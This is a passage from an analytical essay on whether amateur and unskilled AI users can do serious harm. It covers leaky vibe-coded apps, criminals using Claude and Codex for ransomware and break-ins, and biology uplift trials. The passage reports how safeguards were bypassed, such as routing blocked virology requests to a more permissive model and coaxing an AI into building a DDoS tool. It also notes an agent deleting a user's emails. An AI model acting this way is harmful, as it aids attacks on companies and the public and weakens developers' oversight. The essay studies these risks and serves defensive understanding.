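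Better tools reduce the problem without requiring users to learn anything. Deng and colleagues found that telling the AI to produce software ready for real users, or adding security checks to the program that runs it, removed many but not all of the flaws. Wiz recommends that AI assistants set database rules by default. Lovable offers a scan that looks for security problems and can fix them automatically, though users still have to heed its warnings.

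### Small projects and missing incidents

A defender of the second premise can reply that most amateur projects have hardly any users and disappear without anyone noticing. Much of the evidence supports this. Only 11% of the web apps that Deng and colleagues collected were online. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, and very few of those can have attracted many users.

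The problem is also smaller than alarming headline figures suggest. Symbiotic Security scanned 1,072 vibe-coded apps and found some flaw in 98% of them, but only 39 had database tables that anyone could read in full. A larger study by the Hamburg company Crissy Field with the newspaper Handelsblatt found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 34,545 of them used Supabase, and 24,664 sent visitors database records without requiring a login. Many of those records, such as product listings, may have been meant to be public. The 7,403 that included email addresses are a better guide to leaks, although some owners may have meant to publish a contact address.

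| Source | What was checked | Exposed data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIberblick | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 7,403 with email addresses | 21% |
| Social media post quoted by Intruder | 1,645 Lovable apps, in 2025 | 170 with readable databases | 10% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 vibe-coded apps | 39 with fully readable tables | 3.6% |
| Axios | 380,000 public items from several tools | about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data | 1.3% |

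The shares differ so much partly because each team counted something different. Even the lowest share represents thousands of leaks, and a single leak can be large. The Crissy Field study found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages. So most amateur apps probably harm no one, but a minority large enough to matter expose their users' data.

The available figures for agents are worse. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 posts from OpenClaw forums on Reddit between January and July 2026. They found 162 that described a concrete security concern, or about 0.6%. They also kept 180 of the 358 security reports they collected from OpenClaw's page on GitHub. These numbers don't give an accident rate, because they count posts and reports rather than users, and a security concern doesn't necessarily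 involve a break-in.

Public collections of AI incidents can't supply one either, because they start from published reports. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion of Yue's emails, and so does the OECD's monitor, in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The story spread because of Yue's job, so an accountant whose agent did the same thing would probably not appear in either. An agent that gets stuck in a loop and achieves nothing is even less likely to appear. Anyone who judged amateur AI by these collections would therefore conclude that its failures nearly always hurt someone.

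Harmful cases are also missing from the collections, which the reply about unnoticed failures doesn't account for. A thief who copies an open database has no reason to break the app, so its maker and customers may never find out about the theft. If someone later uses the customers' details for fraud, they have no easy way to trace it to the app.

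## Criminals with little technical skill

The argument's third premise is that people who mean harm but lack skill can't use AI to do serious harm. If so, AI tools should make little difference to what unskilled criminals can do. Computer crime is a good test, because a coding agent that builds an app for someone who can't program can also write malicious software for them. Copying an unprotected database takes little skill, because the app's maker has left it open. Breaking into a protected system has usually taken more, and so has writing the software that criminals use once they are inside.

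### Ransomware from someone who seemed unable to write it

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key, and the criminal demands money for the key. Writing ransomware used to require knowledge of cryptography, the inner workings of Windows and how security software detects threats. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a ransomware seller in the UK who seemed unable to handle any of this without Claude, the company's AI model.

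The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The advertisements claimed the product was for education and research. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. The product improved as the seller kept prompting Claude. Early versions had basic encryption, and later ones could stop victims from restoring their files.

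Anthropic considered the software capable and banned the account, but it names no victims, so nobody outside the case knows how much damage the software did. The company also had to judge the seller's skill from how they used Claude, and an able programmer in a hurry might hand everything to an AI too. The seller apparently couldn't fix problems without Claude, which is better evidence of inability. If Anthropic is right, one person with almost no relevant skill was equipping other criminals, who needed even less skill.

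The same report has a clearer case of unskilled people making money. North Korean operatives used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies, and their wages helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy. The operatives that Anthropic observed didn't seem able to write code, fix it or send a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 80% of their Claude use looked like everyday work for an employer. The case shows that AI can replace programming skill, but it doesn't show that AI can replace an organisation, because the operatives had a government supporting them.

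### Fourteen companies and a résumé

The most detailed record of an unskilled attacker at work comes from OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. In 2026 a friend of the OALABS security researchers found an intruder using their server to attack others. The friend copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the intruder's prompts.

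One attacker broke into at least 14 companies with Claude's help. Many of the attacker's prompts were as vague as "recon this", an instruction to find out about a target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, adds that the prompts were full of typing and grammar mistakes.

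The models' safeguards did little to stop him. Claude reported nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex reported one. OALABS points out that an authorised security test and a criminal break-in can involve the same work and often differ only in who pays for the report. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers argue against making the models refuse more because they think this would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to older or less restrictive models.

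The attacker was much worse at making money from the break-ins. He got Claude to rank his victims by how much ransom they might pay, in a report titled "Goldmine", but the logs contain no evidence that anyone paid him. Kashif reports that the attacker also tried and failed to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency.

He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help with his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

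He had some technical skill, since he knew how to run rented servers and regularly copied other people's Claude installations. But judging from the logs, Claude appears to have done most of the technical work of the break-ins. The 14 companies had already lost control of their data, so his failure to get paid did little to help them.

Police in Japan detained a 15-year-old boy suspected of using ChatGPT to build software for an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that the attack deleted 46,812 accounts and disrupted the company's streaming service, Bandai Channel. The boy had no obvious plan to make money, and he reportedly said he had no grudge against the company.

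This is still an accusation, and the report describes him as a self-taught programmer, so ChatGPT may have saved him time rather than given him an ability he lacked. But if the police are right, the case shows that the difficulty of making money from a crime is poor protection, because it doesn't deter people who aren't after money.

### The South Korean ring before and after AI

The alleged leader of the South Korean data-theft ring had previously worked in security, so he was not a beginner. His case still gives a rough measure of how much AI helps criminals, because he started using AI tools partway through.

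Police say the ring broke into about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. At first the leader searched for weak websites with an ordinary scanning program. On 31 August 2026 he started using an AI coding agent and an automated system for testing companies' defences. By 13 October, 44 days later, he had used them to break into 60 organisations, according to 何. That is about 41 a month, roughly 16 times the rate of the previous year, when the ring broke into about 30 organisations, or 2.5 a month.

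The figure of 30 comes from subtraction, and police may have found the recent break-ins easier to trace than the old ones. He may also have worked more hours once the work was going well. But the increase is still impressive unless these explanations account for much of it. Seoul police said that an attack on this scale would previously have taken a group of hackers.

The victims included hospitals, universities and private academies. A funeral company lost 1.22 million records, and some of the academies' records were about children. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that 38 organisations suffered losses and that the ring demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from them, an average of only about $7,200 each. Police detained the alleged leader and were still questioning the other six suspects.

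AI therefore seems to have made one experienced attacker far more productive, though that doesn't show what it would do for a beginner.

### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how much skill matters in general, because journalists and security companies pick the striking ones. Guru, Moix and Klein studied a larger group in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts that they had too little detail about. They compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

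Most of these people wanted help before an attack rather than during one. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Each account then got a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{threat profile} + \text{model's contribution} + \text{impact}$$

The threat profile describes the user, the model's contribution is how much Claude added to the harm the user asked for, and the impact can be observed or merely possible. Security analysts more often multiply the parts of a risk score, so a zero for any part makes the whole score zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

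Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserved attention, and they give an example that a multiplied score would miss. Someone inexperienced, playing with a coding agent, accidentally makes a working attack program that can spread from computer to computer. The program would be dangerous, but the person intended no harm, so multiplying by their intent would give a score of zero.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods, but in the second, more people, including some with low or middling skill, were using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered.

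Guru and colleagues also tested whether the more skilled users were the more worrying ones. Technical sophistication was itself part of the risk score, so they removed it and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically:

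$$0.28^2 \approx 0.08$$

Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. If people's own skill limited what they could do with AI, the correlation should be much higher.

This result has two limitations. The score measures how concerning an account's behaviour was, but a person can ask for something very concerning and then fail to use it. The estimates of skill are also rough, which tends to weaken a correlation.

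The way accounts were selected may also have made skill and risk look less closely related than they are among criminals in general. The study covered only banned accounts, and Anthropic could ban only the people it noticed. It might notice a clumsy user only when they asked for something alarming, but notice a skilled one because of their methods, even if their requests were milder. The most careful criminals may have escaped notice or used an open-weight model instead.

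The rise from 33% to 56% has a similar problem. Both figures are shares of the accounts studied, so the increase could have come from Anthropic getting better at finding serious offenders, which Guru and colleagues accept as a possible part of the explanation. The study is good evidence that people with little skill now use AI to attempt serious attacks, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

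### Fewer people or less skill

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists as a trend that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It mentions a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, several criminals after money and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against multiple victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled people.

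The cases in the report show that a few capable people can now do what used to take many, but they are weaker evidence that the people no longer have to be capable. In one case, Russian spies used AI agents to check whether security products could detect their malicious software and to rebuild it if it was detected. In another, suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in a later theft by one of them. But Anthropic includes this group among "advanced threat actors", and the Russian spies were not amateurs either. Anthropic also says that it picked its most notable cases and that they aren't typical.

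Free tools may make unskilled attackers more dangerous. In Guru and colleagues' study, the only attacker described as scoring the maximum of 100 was behind a suspected state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. This attacker used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but also had scaffolding, software that let Claude carry out large parts of an attack without waiting for a person. Building it must have taken some skill. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download free programs that did much the same job. If so, amateurs can use such scaffolding without being able to build it.

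### Where unskilled attackers get stuck

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited skill who used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between a company's network and the internet. The campaign lasted from 11 January to 18 February 2026. Amazon's security staff also saw it run into good defences.

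The attacker got in through the owners' mistakes, not through flaws in the devices. The owners had left the controls reachable from the internet, with weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. AI helped the attacker find and use such mistakes on a large scale. In several organisations the attacker went on to steal the complete database of staff passwords, and also tried to reach the backup systems, which is often a step towards ransomware.

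The criminals mostly failed at anything harder. Their notes record repeated setbacks, such as targeting software that its owners had already patched and using attacks meant for a different operating system. The AI gave them accurate instructions, but they couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or work out why an attack had failed. When they met serious defences, they moved on to easier victims.

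This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because it shows that skill still mattered after AI had supplied the plans and the code. But 600 devices in under six weeks is a lot of damage for someone who gets stuck so easily. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can skip every well-defended target and still find plenty of victims. The number depends on how many targets they try, $N$, and the share that are weak enough for them, $s$:

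$$V = N s$$

Skill mainly raises $s$, by opening up harder targets, but a criminal with little skill can still raise $N$ by leaving an automated program running. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The system scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 of them, so $s$ was about 0.6%. Scanning ten times as many machines at the same success rate would have produced about 540 victims, though in practice the rate would probably fall as owners repaired the flaw.

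The figures come from researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, who collected AI chat logs and other files that hackers had left exposed. They concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Unskilled users made malicious tools that technically worked but were limited, and couldn't improve them much. Skilled users built systems that astonished the researchers.

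One of the unskilled users wanted software to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They understood little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The AI supplied a basic version before it began to object, and after that the user had to keep persuading it to help whenever something broke. Cisco Talos found no sign that the user had made any money from the tool, but the televisions had started connecting to it.

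Another user knew a lot about mass email but much less about software. They had AI build a system to send messages to tens of millions of old addresses and find out which still worked. The system kept breaking, and Gmail began to limit its messages because an authentication check was failing. Much of the AI's work was repairing problems it had caused.

The French-speaking hacker is harder to classify. Axios correctly describes them as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but the researchers also rated them as intermediate at running systems and breaking into them. As in South Korea, an amateur programmer can still have experience of the crime itself. Many reports about "novices" don't distinguish programming skill from criminal experience.

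### What criminals tell each other

Criminal forums offer evidence that doesn't depend on a company catching anyone. For the largest study of this kind, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums for discussions of AI started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They found 97,895 threads, sorted them by topic with software, and studied about 3,200 closely.

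Researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners take up the technical side of cybercrime. Several sellers advertised unrestricted chatbots supposedly designed for crime, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. The makers of one such product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". People who got useful code from AI could generally program already. One forum member explained that someone who couldn't program would not know which part of the code had broken or how to ask for a fix.

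Experienced members also mocked the beginners' efforts. After one user posted instructions for disguising malicious software with AI, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could do the job in an hour a day.

AI had made more difference to crimes that depend on volume and need little hacking. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and write to the targets of romance scams. Even in these crimes, they reported a lot of manual work and uncertain profits.

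Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, because AI coding tools had improved sharply around the start of that year. From January, forum members started using Claude in large numbers, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

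*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found a similar pattern in fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum where the British ransomware seller advertised. The paper divides fraud into six stages, and most of the talk about AI was about the stage in which criminals build up their capability. The stages in which they carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. The paper concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

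Forums, too, give an incomplete picture. A criminal with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret, and someone who can ask Claude for help may no longer need to ask a forum. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups and government hackers. They argue that sellers on these forums would gain customers and status by demonstrating a method that worked, so such methods should have left more traces. That is a fair point for the period they covered, but the South Korean ring adopted its AI tools seven weeks after their data ended.

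The forum research also suggests that beginners gained little from AI partly because they could already do a lot with tools made by others. Unskilled criminals have long used other people's scripts, often without understanding them, and since the 2000s they have also been able to rent services such as access to a network of infected computers. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got more out of these ready-made tools than out of AI coding tools. This supports the premise that AI adds little for unskilled criminals, but it undermines the underlying assumption that people without skill can't do much damage.

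The evidence from forums and from break-ins is easier to reconcile if breaking in and making money are separate problems. AI seems to have made breaking in much easier for some people with modest skill. It has helped less with making money, which involves negotiating with victims, selling stolen data and moving money without attracting attention. Forum members care about profit, so they see an attack that earns nothing as a failure, even if it harms the companies whose data it exposed.

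### Poor concealment

Unskilled criminals might still be only a limited danger if they were caught quickly. The man who attacked 14 companies revealed his identity, and the Russian-speaking attacker kept plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. One of the suspected ShinyHunters associates, who was more capable, also exposed the address of a server used in the thefts. AI tools add to the criminal's risk of exposure because many keep a log of everything the user asked for.

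These mistakes helped investigators a great deal, but generally after the damage was done. The South Korean ring operated for about 13 months. OALABS learned about the man in Addis Ababa only because the owner of one hacked server examined it closely before cleaning it, and by then the man had broken into the companies.

These cases also cannot show how common such mistakes are. Amazon, OALABS and Cisco all found their attackers because the attackers had left files where others could get them. An equally unskilled attacker who kept their files private would not appear in these reports. The same problem affects the evidence about how skill limits attackers, since people who are careless with their files may be careless in other ways too.

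### When faulty ransomware destroys files

Bugs in a criminal's software usually help the victim, but ransomware can be an exception. It has to scramble the files and also preserve the key that unscrambles them. If it scrambles the files but loses the key, nobody can restore them, including the criminal, and paying the ransom achieves nothing.

An unskilled developer could easily miss this fault. The files become unreadable and the ransom note appears, so the program seems to work. The fault shows up only when someone tries to recover the files, and the criminal may already have the money by then. Established gangs have some reason to test recovery, because victims stop paying a gang that can't return their files. A newcomer has no reputation to lose and may not know that recovery needs testing.

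WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, had a related defect. It gave many victims the same few payment addresses, so its makers couldn't reliably tell who had paid. The American and British governments blamed North Korean hackers, who were experienced, so amateurs aren't the only ones who make this kind of careless mistake.

AI-written code may be especially prone to such faults when nobody checks it. AWS noted that the Russian-speaking attacker's AI-written scanning tool worked in ordinary cases but failed in unusual ones. When a scanning tool fails this way, the attacker only misses a victim, but ransomware that mishandles an unusually large or oddly formatted file could destroy it.

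The British seller's ransomware came with a separate program for recovering files, and Anthropic doesn't report that this program ever failed. But the ransomware deleted the backup copies that Windows makes automatically, so a victim with no other backup would have depended on the recovery program. If a buyer had found a fault in it after Anthropic banned the seller's account, the seller would have needed another AI model to fix it.

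In the formula for expected harm, a criminal's incompetence normally lowers $p_m$, the probability that they achieve the harm they intend, but a fault like this raises $H_m$, the average damage when they do. If incompetence halved an attacker's chance of success but tripled the loss from each successful attack, the expected harm would rise by half. Victims would lose more, even though the criminal might earn less because fewer people would pay once the fault became known.

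## Biological weapons and the limits of AI help

An AI agent can carry out most of a computer break-in by itself, but making a biological weapon requires a person to handle living material in a laboratory. Biological weapons are therefore the strongest case for the third premise, that people who mean harm but lack skill can't use AI to do serious harm.

Much of what laboratory workers know is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't easily pick it up from reading. A beginner can read in a manual that a sample must be kept free of contamination, but it takes practice to do that reliably, to see that cells look unhealthy, or to guess which step went wrong when nothing grows. Beginners in software also get quicker feedback than beginners in a laboratory, because a program that fails usually prints an error message they can paste into a chat. A failed culture may show nothing for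 days, and a beginner who doesn't know what they are looking at will struggle to describe it to an AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known test of how much this matters happened long before chatbots. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons work. It draws on long interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

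The cult began with biological weapons, setting up its first laboratory in 1990. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The production methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

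*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded from this failure that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many had alleged. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, put the difference down to tacit knowledge. He said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

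Aum's chemists made the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The attack was only a partial success by the cult's own standards, because the sarin was impure and the cult released it crudely.

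Aum's case supports the third premise as far as biology goes. If a rich group with trained scientists couldn't make a working biological weapon in several years, a lone beginner would probably do worse. But the cult was still dangerous, because it could turn to an easier weapon. Bleek adds in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state group or person to make and spread this kind of weapon, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. They killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax for the US Army, though some experts doubt it. If the FBI was right, the one attempt that killed anyone came from a person who already had hands-on skill. Two cases are little evidence, and neither shows what a group could do with an AI system answering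 its questions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on that comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

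The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. Everyone first got four hours of training in using AI. After that, they were taught only safety and had to work out for themselves which materials to pick from a list that included irrelevant ones.

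The trial had five tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The first task was a basic exercise in measuring liquids, and the last was measuring genetic material. The three in between, which Hong and colleagues treated as the core, were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They had registered in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three.

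| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |

The group without AI did slightly better on the main result, but the difference was not statistically significant. Too few people finished to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

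The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though the difference came close to significance across all participants only for cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. After seeing the data, they added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. With it, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

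The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show good technique. The AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but it often chose the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

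One finding counts against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one, which the planners had not expected. Nine people across the two groups also completed all three core tasks. However, they worked in a laboratory that others had built, equipped and stocked, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so none of them showed that they could run such a project alone.

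The trial's models are also old. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Choosing the right DNA sequence is done on a computer, and newer models are likely to make fewer of the mistakes that held people back at that step. By December 2026 an ordinary gaming computer can probably run an open-weight model that beats the trial's models on general tests. Users have also had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

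### Why novices do so much better on paper

Results are very different in studies of written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices hard problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

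The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and some participants already had experience testing AI models. Even so, a fourfold gain is too large for these problems alone to explain.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. This slightly weakens the idea that novices can borrow a model's capability, since someone who can't judge an answer may ignore a good one. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

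Zhang and colleagues used much the same generation of models as Hong and colleagues, so better AI can't explain the gap between their results. A simple formula can. Let $k$ be the chance that a person gets the instructions right, and $h$ the chance that they can then carry them out:

$$P(\text{success}) = k\,h, \qquad \text{largest possible gain from better instructions} = \frac{1}{k}$$

If people with only the internet would get the instructions right 25% of the time, perfect advice could quadruple their success, but if the figure is 80%, it could raise their success by at most a quarter. Someone with eight weeks, unlimited attempts and YouTube is much more likely to find workable instructions than someone facing a hard exam question. AI also did little to improve $h$, which depends on the person's manual skill. The formula is a simplification, because an AI that helps someone interpret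 a failed attempt also improves $h$ over time, but it shows how AI can produce a fourfold gain on written questions and only a small one in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues mention tools that automate laboratory work and displays that guide a beginner's movements. Either would raise $h$ directly, and the laboratory result would then be much weaker evidence of what a novice can do.

### How developers judge their models

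AI companies have mostly relied on written tests. To test Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used the internet alone, and others used a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed a notable benefit, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

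Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November 2026 the company also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2.

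The lower threshold concerns unskilled people, and Anthropic no longer assumes that their lack of skill is enough protection. Meaningful help is still far short of a finished weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the stronger Mythos 5 to develop them.

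OpenAI made a similar decision earlier. Its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with novices using 2026 models, so recent judgements rest on other evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from exercises in which teams, some of them experts, wrote research plans with Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated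 how new its ideas were.

These exercises concerned the higher threshold and measured planning rather than laboratory work. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had found that the verdict on the previous model depended mostly on that model's failures in tests run by people. Those tests are slow to repeat for every release.

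The threshold has also shifted. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 by whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. It now asks whether the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording looks harder to meet. The change matters less for novices than for capable groups. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

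The public doesn't get these models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology filters and organisations must apply to use Mythos. Such filters also hinder ordinary science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless, but kept blocking risky work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

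### Misuse that Anthropic has reported

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of these people were working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them meant harm. They had got around its ban on use from certain countries, and some had hidden the purpose of their work.

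The most troubling case involved a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. One funding application was about making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude's filters blocked those requests, so the developers configured the platform to send such questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

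In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on newer models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help. A third user got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms. The filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

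These cases fit the view that in biology, AI helps most when the user already has a laboratory and knows how to work in it. A scientist can check a plan and carry it out, and AI also saves them time. Anthropic doesn't take the cases as a sign that Claude's help poses an imminent biological threat. When it reviewed 30 days of use linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

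The lack of novices among the five is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic considers open malice a common sign of an unsophisticated user, and it deliberately reported cases whose purpose was hard to see. A beginner who asked outright for a weapon would have triggered the filters and been left out of the report. No company would have noticed a beginner who asked an open-weight model the same question at home.

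## Do weak capability and weak safety go together?

Anthropic can filter biology requests and investigate misuse because it spends heavily on safety as well as on capability. If the argument's fourth premise is right, spending heavily on both is normal, and developers who are bad at safety are also bad at capability.

People who discuss this premise often merge three questions that have different answers: whether more capable models do better on safety tests, whether more capable developers take more care, and whether their failures do less damage.

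### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

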